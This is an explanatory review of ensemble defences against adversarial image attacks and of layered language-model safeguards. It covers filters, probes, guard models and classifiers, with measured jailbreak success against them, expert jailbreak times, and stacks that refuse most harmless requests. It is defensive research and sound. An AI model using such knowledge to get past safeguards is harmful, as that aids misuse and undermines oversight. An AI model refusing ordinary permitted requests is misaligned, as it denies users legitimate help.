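A gradient describes a network only at one image. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, instead compared the fragile features that the members rely on, following the account of transfer by Ilyas and colleagues. Their training procedure takes two images, say a cat and a ship, and alters the ship slightly until one member's inner activations resemble those it produces for the cat. To a person the result is still a ship, but that member sees a cat. The procedure then trains every other member to classify the altered image as a ship. Member i therefore minimises

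Σⱼ L( fᵢ(x′ⱼ), y_s ), summed over all j ≠ i

where x′ⱼ is the image altered to mislead member j and y_s is its real label. The members take turns, and the procedure makes new altered images for each batch of training data.

In adversarial training, a network learns to resist attacks crafted against it, so it has to stop relying on fragile features. A DVERGE member only has to resist attacks crafted against the other members. It can do that by relying on different fragile features from theirs, so it loses less accuracy on clean images.

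The method greatly reduced transfer between members. With three networks on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation limit of 0.03, only 3–6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another. The rate was 60–70% between ADP members and over 80% between two of the three members trained with the gradient alignment loss. So the gradient alignment loss had not reliably made its members fail on different examples.

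Yang and colleagues tested each ensemble against attacks transferred from models outside it. They used 30 adversarial versions of each image and counted the image as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 correctly. DVERGE did better than ADP and the gradient alignment loss in these tests and in white-box tests, and improved as they added members. But they call its white-box robustness "still quite low" and say they expected this, because the method spreads the weaknesses among the members without removing them. An attacker who knows every member can combine changes that exploit several weaknesses, as with the two models that relied on different marks in the images of 3s and 7s.

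### Smoothness as well as angle

*TRS* (2021) explains mathematically why separating the gradients isn't enough. Two jagged decision boundaries can cross at right angles almost everywhere and still run close together, so the same image can easily end up on the wrong side of both. The paper therefore bounds the probability of transfer using both the angle between the gradients and β, the fastest rate at which either gradient can change as the image moves. For a targeted attack with a small L2 limit ε, the probability is at most

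(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( ℓ − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

The numerator adds the two models' average losses on clean images. ℓ is the lowest loss that either model gives the attacker's target label on a clean image, B is the greatest gradient length, and S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, which also determined how hard it was to evade two flat defences. It appears here because the direction midway between the two gradients is the one that lines up best with both.

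Smoothness can affect the bound far more than the angle between the gradients. Suppose the average losses add up to 0.2, ℓ is 4, and ε and B are both 1. With β = 0.5, the bound is 13% if the gradients are parallel and 11% if they are perpendicular. With β = 2, the bound rises to 68% even if the gradients are perpendicular.

There is also a lower bound on transfer between smooth models, which rises as their gradients become more alike. It has roughly the form

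C − k · √(1 − S′)

where S′ is the lowest cosine between the gradients and C and k are positive constants. As the models become less smooth, C falls and k rises, so the angle says less and less about how often examples will transfer.

The training method that follows from this adds two penalties for each pair of members. One is the absolute value of the cosine between their gradients. It favours perpendicular gradients over opposed ones, because models with opposed gradients would contradict each other. The other is the combined length of the two gradients at the worst point near the training image, which a PGD search has to find. The paper compares several ensembles on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step white-box PGD attack:

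| Ensemble | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Gradient alignment loss | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Angle penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Angle and gradient length at the image itself | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The angle penalty did not help by itself. Most of TRS's advantage came from shortening the gradients throughout the neighbourhood of each image, which should also make each member harder to fool on its own. This comparison doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of diversity, though the paper reports that both penalties contribute. TRS's 15.1% accuracy at a limit of 0.02 is much lower than the 46% that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept at a limit more than 1.5 times as large.

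### Reweighting the members

These evaluations mostly attacked the average of the members' outputs. Yu, Gao and Xu explain in *MORA* (2022) why this overstates the robustness of ensembles with diverse gradients. If two members' gradients point in nearly opposite directions, they cancel when the attack adds them, and what remains may not lead to an adversarial example. The softmax that turns each member's logits into probabilities can weaken the gradient further.

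An attack can succeed while most members are still right, because a few extreme scores can outweigh the rest when the ensemble averages them. An attack that gives every member equal weight may waste distortion on members it doesn't need to fool.

MORA weights each member according to how easy it is to attack, and updates the weights during the search. It also uses momentum, a changing step size and several target classes. For ensembles that vote, it replaces the vote with a steep softmax so that the gradient doesn't vanish. Yu and colleagues tested it on ADP, the gradient alignment loss, DVERGE, TRS and other defences, combining the members of each by averaging probabilities, by averaging logits and by voting.

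Yu and colleagues report that MORA reduced most of the defences to or near 0% accuracy, at a perturbation limit of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, often in far fewer iterations than earlier attacks. The defences were already weak at 0.02, where PGD had left little accuracy, but the result shows that the small differences between them in earlier tests were partly due to how poorly the earlier attacks worked against diverse gradients.

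Researchers still disagree about which kind of diversity matters. *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* (2025) lists definitions based on disagreement between members' predictions, their losses on each other's adversarial examples, and the angle between their gradients. It says that fundamental problems remain open.

### Many weak defences instead of a few

All of these ensembles had few members. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) agree that attackers can easily get past small sets of weak defences, but argue that large and varied sets can be strong. Each member of Athena transforms the image, for example by rotating, shifting, compressing or denoising it, then classifies it with a network trained on images transformed in the same way. The researchers built 72 members for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, and combined them by voting, averaging or picking one at random.

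Most of the evidence in Athena's favour comes from static attacks, which use adversarial examples made against an undefended classifier. On CIFAR-100, the ensembles usually made fewer errors than an adversarially trained network. Under one attack that changes only a few pixels, averaging the members' logits gave an error rate of 34.6%, compared with 50.4% for adversarial training and 52.3% for a randomly chosen member. When Meng and colleagues assembled random sets of 2 to 14 members, the worst sets of each size did better as the size increased. But success against static attacks was to be expected, because transforming an image disrupts a change that the attacker fitted to the untransformed image.

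Two kinds of black-box attack gave mixed results. Meng and colleagues trained surrogates on up to 5,000 labelled queries and tested the resulting adversarial examples on a 12-member version. At one of the larger distortion limits, 60% of the examples transferred, compared with 72% for the undefended network. An attack that used only the returned labels did worse. With budgets of 100 to 5,000 queries, its examples were 1.4 to 16 times as far from the originals in L2 distance as those it produced against the undefended network.

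Their main white-box attack is greedy. It picks one member, adds a small one-step change designed to fool it, checks which other members that change also fools, and then moves on to a member that still gives the right answer. It stops when it has fooled enough members or reached the distortion limit. Meng and colleagues measured distortion as the L2 length of the change divided by the L2 length of the image. They attacked a majority vote of the 22 CIFAR-100 members using 500 images:

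| Distortion limit | Examples that fooled the vote | Time per example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4% | under 2 seconds |
| 0.275 | 71.8% | 34 seconds |

An attack on the undefended classifier was 170 times faster than the 34 seconds needed here. On MNIST, where the attacker faced 72 members, each example took about ten minutes, 310 times as long as without the defence. Meng and colleagues present this slowdown as a benefit of having many members, and point out that the changes to the images were easy to see.

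The greedy attack gives a poor estimate of what a determined attacker would need. It works on one member at a time, doesn't check whether a new change undoes an earlier one, and never optimises a single objective for the whole vote. A second attack averaged the loss over the members and over random rotations, shifts and noise. It succeeded more often as the attacker gained access to more members, without needing more distortion. But those random operations only partly matched Athena's own transformations. An attacker with full knowledge could include Athena's transformations directly, using approximate gradients where necessary. Even 34 seconds is a short time for an attacker who needs only one image.

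Meng and colleagues also added a detector, adapted from Feinman's published code, to the MNIST version. It caught 89.8% of the white-box examples, and the combined system handled more than 90% of them correctly, either by detecting them or by giving the right label. But the greedy attack was not designed to evade the detector, so this part of the test was static.

Sitawarin and colleagues' results on random transformations suggest how much a better attack can matter, although Athena differs because it trains a separate network for each transformation. The Athena figures given here come from its inventors.

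### Mixtures chosen by game theory

A defender who already has several defences can also choose how often to use each. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun et al., 2022) treats this as a game in which the defender chooses defences, the attacker chooses attacks, and either may choose at random. The defender looks for the mixture of defences that gives the highest accuracy against the attacker's best response.

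For example, suppose an attack designed for defence A leaves A with 20% accuracy and B with 70%, while an attack designed for B leaves A with 80% and B with 30%. A defender who always uses B can count on only 30%. If he uses A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, he gets 50% accuracy against either attack.

This guarantee covers only the attacks that the defender included in the calculation. It doesn't rule out, for example, a joint attack that leaves both defences with 35% accuracy. Against that attack, no mixture could do better than 35%, and most of the gain would disappear. Rathbun and colleagues also developed attacks aimed at combinations.

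### Members that are already robust

Combining members is more promising if each is robust on its own, because the ensemble then doesn't depend entirely on the members failing differently. Grefenstette and colleagues, for example, found that adversarially training two networks as one ensemble made them more robust than training them separately and then combining them.

Yang and colleagues added adversarial training to DVERGE and compared ensembles of five networks. The combination was more accurate on clean images and resisted transferred examples better than adversarial training alone, but it did worse against white-box attacks with larger distortions. They explain that networks of a fixed size have limited capacity, so learning the fragile features that make the members diverse leaves less room for robust ones. A defender who adds diversity training to adversarial training may therefore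 lose some white-box robustness.

A cheaper method averages the parameters of a single network over the course of its training. If θ is the current set of parameters, each training step updates the average by

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

and the defender uses θ′ in the finished network. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes this as an approximation to an ensemble. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, it raised robust accuracy by 1.41 percentage points, or by 0.73 points when the training used additional data. These gains are small, but the result is an ordinary network, with no vote or selection rule that might hide the gradient from an attack.

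In computer security, *CARE* (2024) reports that an adaptive attack easily defeats a simple ensemble defence. The paper proposes a defence that combines adversarial training with a search for the most robust weighting of the members, and claims that this defence resists several attacks at once as well as adaptive ones. The paper's adaptive attacks either combine several attack methods or transfer examples made against an ensemble. These are harder tests than a single standard attack, but they are general methods and may miss a weakness specific to the new defence.

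Some gains can be proved using certificates. A certificate is a proof that no change of size r or less to a given input will alter a classifier's answer. If more than half the members of a voting ensemble have certificates for the same label up to size r, the ensemble's vote is also certified up to r.

Averaging can do more. Let mᵢ be the lead in logits that member i gives the right class over the next-highest one, negative if the member is wrong. Suppose that moving the image by an L2 distance of 1 can change the difference between any two of a member's logits by at most K. The average of k members is then certified up to a distance of at least

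(m₁ + … + m_k) / (k · K)

whenever this is positive. Suppose that K is 1 and that, on each image, two of three members lead by 3 while the third is wrong by 1, with each member wrong on a different third of the images. Every member alone fails on a third of the images. The average is right on all of them, and certified up to 1.67. Here different failures do make the ensemble stronger, because the bound on K already limits what any attacker can do to each member.

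Randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer, gets a guarantee from a single network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the right answer on a share p > ½ of all noisy copies, then no change smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in L2 distance can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The guarantee holds because a small move leaves most of the noisy copies looking as if they came from the original image, so the vote can shift only so far. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, the certified distance is 0.32. If the defender replaces the network with an ensemble that raises p to 95%, the distance grows to 0.41.

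In Meng and colleagues' static tests on CIFAR-100, the error rate of randomised smoothing stayed between 57% and 65% for all the attacks and strengths they tried, but it made more errors than the undefended network on clean and slightly altered images.

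## Layered safeguards around language models

An attacker who wants a harmful answer from a language model can rewrite the whole prompt, provided the model still understands the request, whereas someone who alters an image has to stay close to the original. Distances between decision boundaries therefore do little to predict how well a stack of filters, guard models and activation probes will resist attacks. It still matters whether the safeguards miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed write that the security literature recommended layering safeguards but contained no measurements of this overlap for any pair, and they set out to measure it.

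### Three quantities

Overlap between safeguards can mean at least three things:

- **Behaviour-level co-vulnerability** is the extent to which the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker optimises a separate prompt against each.
- **Prompt-level co-failure** is the extent to which two safeguards fail on the same prompt. The formula for joint failure requires this quantity.
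- **Assembled-stack residual** is the attack success rate when the attacker optimises against the whole stack.

Even if two safeguards let through the same requests, each may block the attack prompts that beat the other. Neither result predicts whether an attacker who targets both at once will find a prompt that gets past both. The result for the whole stack also depends on the order of its stages, because some stages change the input to later ones.

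### Seven safeguards on two small models

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards. A likelihood filter blocks prompts containing a passage to which the protected model assigns low probability. An anomaly filter checks for unusual text using simple statistics rather than a model. Two probes, which are linear classifiers, read the protected model's activations at a middle layer and an early layer. A guard model with eight billion parameters screens both prompts and answers. A refusal prompt, added to the protected model's instructions, primes it to refuse harmful requests. The remaining safeguard takes a vote over four scrambled copies of the user's prompt. The filters and probes had thresholds intended to block 1% of a collection of 805 ordinary instructions.

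The protected models were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, two small open models from 2023. Vicuna, which refuses less readily, was the main target, because researchers can't measure whether safeguards fail together unless they sometimes fail. The attacker knew each safeguard and optimised prompts against it for 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this attack three times with different random seeds, then did the same with a second attack that searches for prompts in another way. They also counted refusals of 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. The results for Vicuna were:

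| Safeguard | Success of main attack | Success of second attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Vote over scrambled copies | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

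Only the guard model offered much protection against the main attack. The vote helped a little, and the other five made no measurable difference.

The second attack tried about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts and did worse against everything except the guard model, which it got past 19% of the time instead of 3%. The guard model hardly helped against this attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that it stopped 81% of the attempts, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all. The refusal prompt, which was useless against the main attack, protected best against this one. A defender who tested with only one of the two attacks could easily have kept the wrong safeguard.

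The likelihood filter's success depended even more on the type of attack. It blocked all 100 prompts that contained a string of improbable text but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the main attack. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of harmful requests in their original wording but none of the optimised prompts. The early-layer probe was better at distinguishing two harmless collections of text than at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, so it had largely learned to recognise topics.

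### Do the same requests get past separate safeguards?

To see whether the safeguards failed on the same requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 requests got past each safeguard under the main attack and correlated the results for each pair. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

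Yet three runs of the attack against the unprotected model were also correlated, with a pairwise average of 0.620. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, by at most 0.026. This excess is far too small to be meaningful, since the three correlations behind the average ranged from 0.564 to 0.658 and the uncertainty interval for a pair was typically 0.343 wide. The second attack led to the same conclusion, with a largest excess of 0.030.

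Much of the agreement arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often the unprotected model complied with each request, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. By this measure, difficulty accounts for 71% of the association. The share was 48% under the second attack and 34% on Llama-2, so it depends on more than the safeguards.

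The grading was noisy. An automated grader decided whether each answer was harmful enough to count as a success, and it gave different verdicts in 4.7% of pairs of identical calls. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, which a second grader then judged. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the grader's verdicts. These labels matched the grader's verdicts on 79% of a sample where its repeated verdicts had been unanimous, but on only 56% of those where they had been split. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 3% and 74%, though they could hide smaller differences. When human labels replaced the grader's verdicts where available, the agreement between unprotected runs fell to 0.594, and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it.

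A more serious limitation is that most of the safeguards did almost nothing against the main attack. If a filter never blocks the attacker's prompts, attacking it is the same as attacking the unprotected model again. Two such filters should therefore agree about as well as two unprotected runs, regardless of how similar their designs are. Only one of the 21 pairs, the guard model and the vote, combined two safeguards that each reduced the attack's success. The guard model let so few requests through that its correlations with the other safeguards, all 0.11 or less, provide little information. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method is informative only for weak safeguards. Their result therefore does not show whether two effective safeguards would fail together.

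### Do safeguards fail on the same prompt?

To test whether safeguards failed on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 prompts from one round of attacks through each safeguard separately. The correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.016 to 1. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both always returned the unprotected model's answer. The anomaly filter blocked 7 of the 800, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard model 786.

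They could tell this because they had also run the prompts through the unprotected model. On Llama-2, the same check showed that a high block rate can be misleading. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results still correlated at 0.965 with the unprotected model's, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The anomaly filter blocked only 295, but its correlation was lower, at 0.520, because it stopped prompts that would have worked.

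### What gets past the assembled stack?

A defender who has tested each safeguard separately might predict that the stack will fail only on requests that got past every one of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with attacks on the assembled safeguards:

| Safeguards protecting Vicuna | Success against the assembled stack | Prediction from separate tests | Success against the strongest member alone |
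|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood and anomaly filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter and vote | 66% | 59% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six safeguards without the guard model improved on the best of them by 7 percentage points, instead of the 17 predicted from the separate tests. With the guard model included, too few attacks succeeded to show whether the full stack differed from the guard model alone. On Llama-2, the six-member stack let through 6.3% of attacks, while the predicted rate was 1.3% and its strongest member alone let through 5.3%.

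Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions among the safeguards. Chance could also explain much of it. A search for a working prompt sometimes fails on a request where another search would succeed. With no safeguard, one run of the main attack succeeds on 74% of requests. But if two runs have a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on a share of only

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.667

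or about 67%. This gap of 7 points is about as large as the gaps for the four pairs, though here there are no safeguards to interact. The prediction treats an unlucky search as if a safeguard had stopped it, and each additional safeguard brings another search that may be unlucky. Whatever the cause, separate tests made the stack look stronger than it was.

Attacks on other pipelines have exposed larger gaps. *STACK* (McKenzie et al., 2025) reports that an attack on a whole pipeline raised the success rate from 0% to 71%.

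The separate tests also underestimated false refusals. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time on Vicuna, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Unlucky searches can't explain the difference, because the harmless requests involved no search and the refusal rate was identical in all three repeats. The refusal prompt and the vote both change how the model answers, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

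On a separate set of 400 harmless requests designed to test for excessive refusal, the stack refused 398. It would presumably refuse ordinary questions less often, since both sets contain requests that are easily mistaken for harmful ones. Even so, adding six safeguards to the guard model raised false refusals on the first set from 26% to 83%, while reducing the main attack's success by less than one percentage point.

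These figures come from two small models and one set of harmful requests, so we can't use them to predict the success rate against a current commercial system. Results differed even between the two test models. With no safeguard, the main attack succeeded on about 15% of requests to Llama-2. All seven safeguards together stopped all 300 attempts, but they also refused every harmless request in both test sets.

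### Rules and language-model judges

Safeguards built in very different ways may overlap less. Yang (2026) tested this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using five safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. One was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of a proposed action, and the other four were language models asked to judge the action. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 that should be blocked.

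The rules missed 13.4% of those 560, and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% would have got past both, and 1.3% did. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent misses would have let 1.1% past both, but 5.2% got through.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

where g is the geometric mean of the members' miss rates. Two independent layers give n = 2. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Every pair of judges was worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, while the rules and one judge were worth between 1.9 and 2.1. These ranges count a decision to ask a human as a miss. Choosing judges from different companies brought no clear advantage. When Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, its pairs with the other judges were worth about 1.3 layers each.

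Making one safeguard more accurate doesn't necessarily improve the stack. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed.

The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection from areas they weren't written for. On another team's collection of risky code, the combination of rules and a judge was only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. No attacker tried to get around the safeguards in any of these tests, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

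### What developers' own tests show

The best published evidence in favour of layering comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare their implementation of that design with three newer ones. They paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many harmful requests. The attackers had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

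| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost relative to the first system | User traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

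In the final system, a probe reads the protected model's activations during every conversation. When the probe's score is high enough, which happened in about 5.5% of user traffic, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In roughly 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in sufficient detail. The refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the 83% that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured, though their harmless requests were much harder to tell from harmful ones than ordinary traffic is.

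These results are encouraging, but the counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, attackers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different versions of Anthropic's models, and the researchers changed the target questions and the payments between some tests. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with a small and a larger classifier, using substantial effort and automated tools.

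Some improvements came from changes other than adding layers. A single classifier that read the prompt and answer together seemed to do better than two classifiers that each read one of them, because some harmful exchanges look harmless when either part is read alone. The single classifier also took more compute to run, so some of the gain may have come from using a larger model.

The evidence for combining a probe with a classifier is more direct. Cunningham and colleagues tested both on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts. The combination let through fewer successful attacks than either did alone, while combining two classifiers brought only a modest gain. The scores of the probe and the classifier were also less correlated than those of the two classifiers, which fits Yang's finding that safeguards of different kinds overlap less. But the attacks were static, made before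 the combination existed. The researchers also chose the weights for combining the scores on the same exchanges they used to measure the gain, though equal weights worked almost as well.

Anthropic's probe did well, whereas the middle-layer probe on Vicuna stopped none of the optimised prompts. One likely reason is that Alotaibi and Ahmed let their attacker check every candidate prompt against the probe, while Anthropic's paid attackers had no access to its probe's parameters. The probes also differed, as Anthropic's read every layer of a much more capable model. Anthropic's results are therefore good evidence about attackers who can only send queries, but weaker evidence about attackers who have obtained the safeguards or built a close copy.

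OpenAI also relies on layers for GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it rates as having critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a combination of refusal training, classifiers, some of which read activations, and later searches for misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure measures only the model's own refusals, not the protection the other layers add. OpenAI claims that Astra handles harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones, but expects the extra checks to interrupt some legitimate work.

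### The cost to an attacker

Safeguards can be worthwhile even if a determined attacker eventually gets through. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

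It links this progress to extra layers of safeguards at several companies, including better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Because the two systems differed in several ways, the roughly fortyfold increase in effort can't be credited to combining safeguards alone. A single much better safeguard might have produced a similar increase.

The institute has nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

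Slowing attackers down and making more of their attempts fail matters more for an online service than for an image classifier they can copy and study privately, because the service's provider can watch for repeated attempts, ban the account and repair the weakness. The UK AI Security Institute also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems allow time for other protective measures before cheaper models with the same dangerous abilities become widely available.

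Layered safeguards protect better in some cases than in others. The institute often found jailbreaks much more easily for requests unrelated to biological misuse, because some monitoring models cover only one subject. Layers protect least when developers publish a model's parameters, since anyone running the model can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off the monitors around it.
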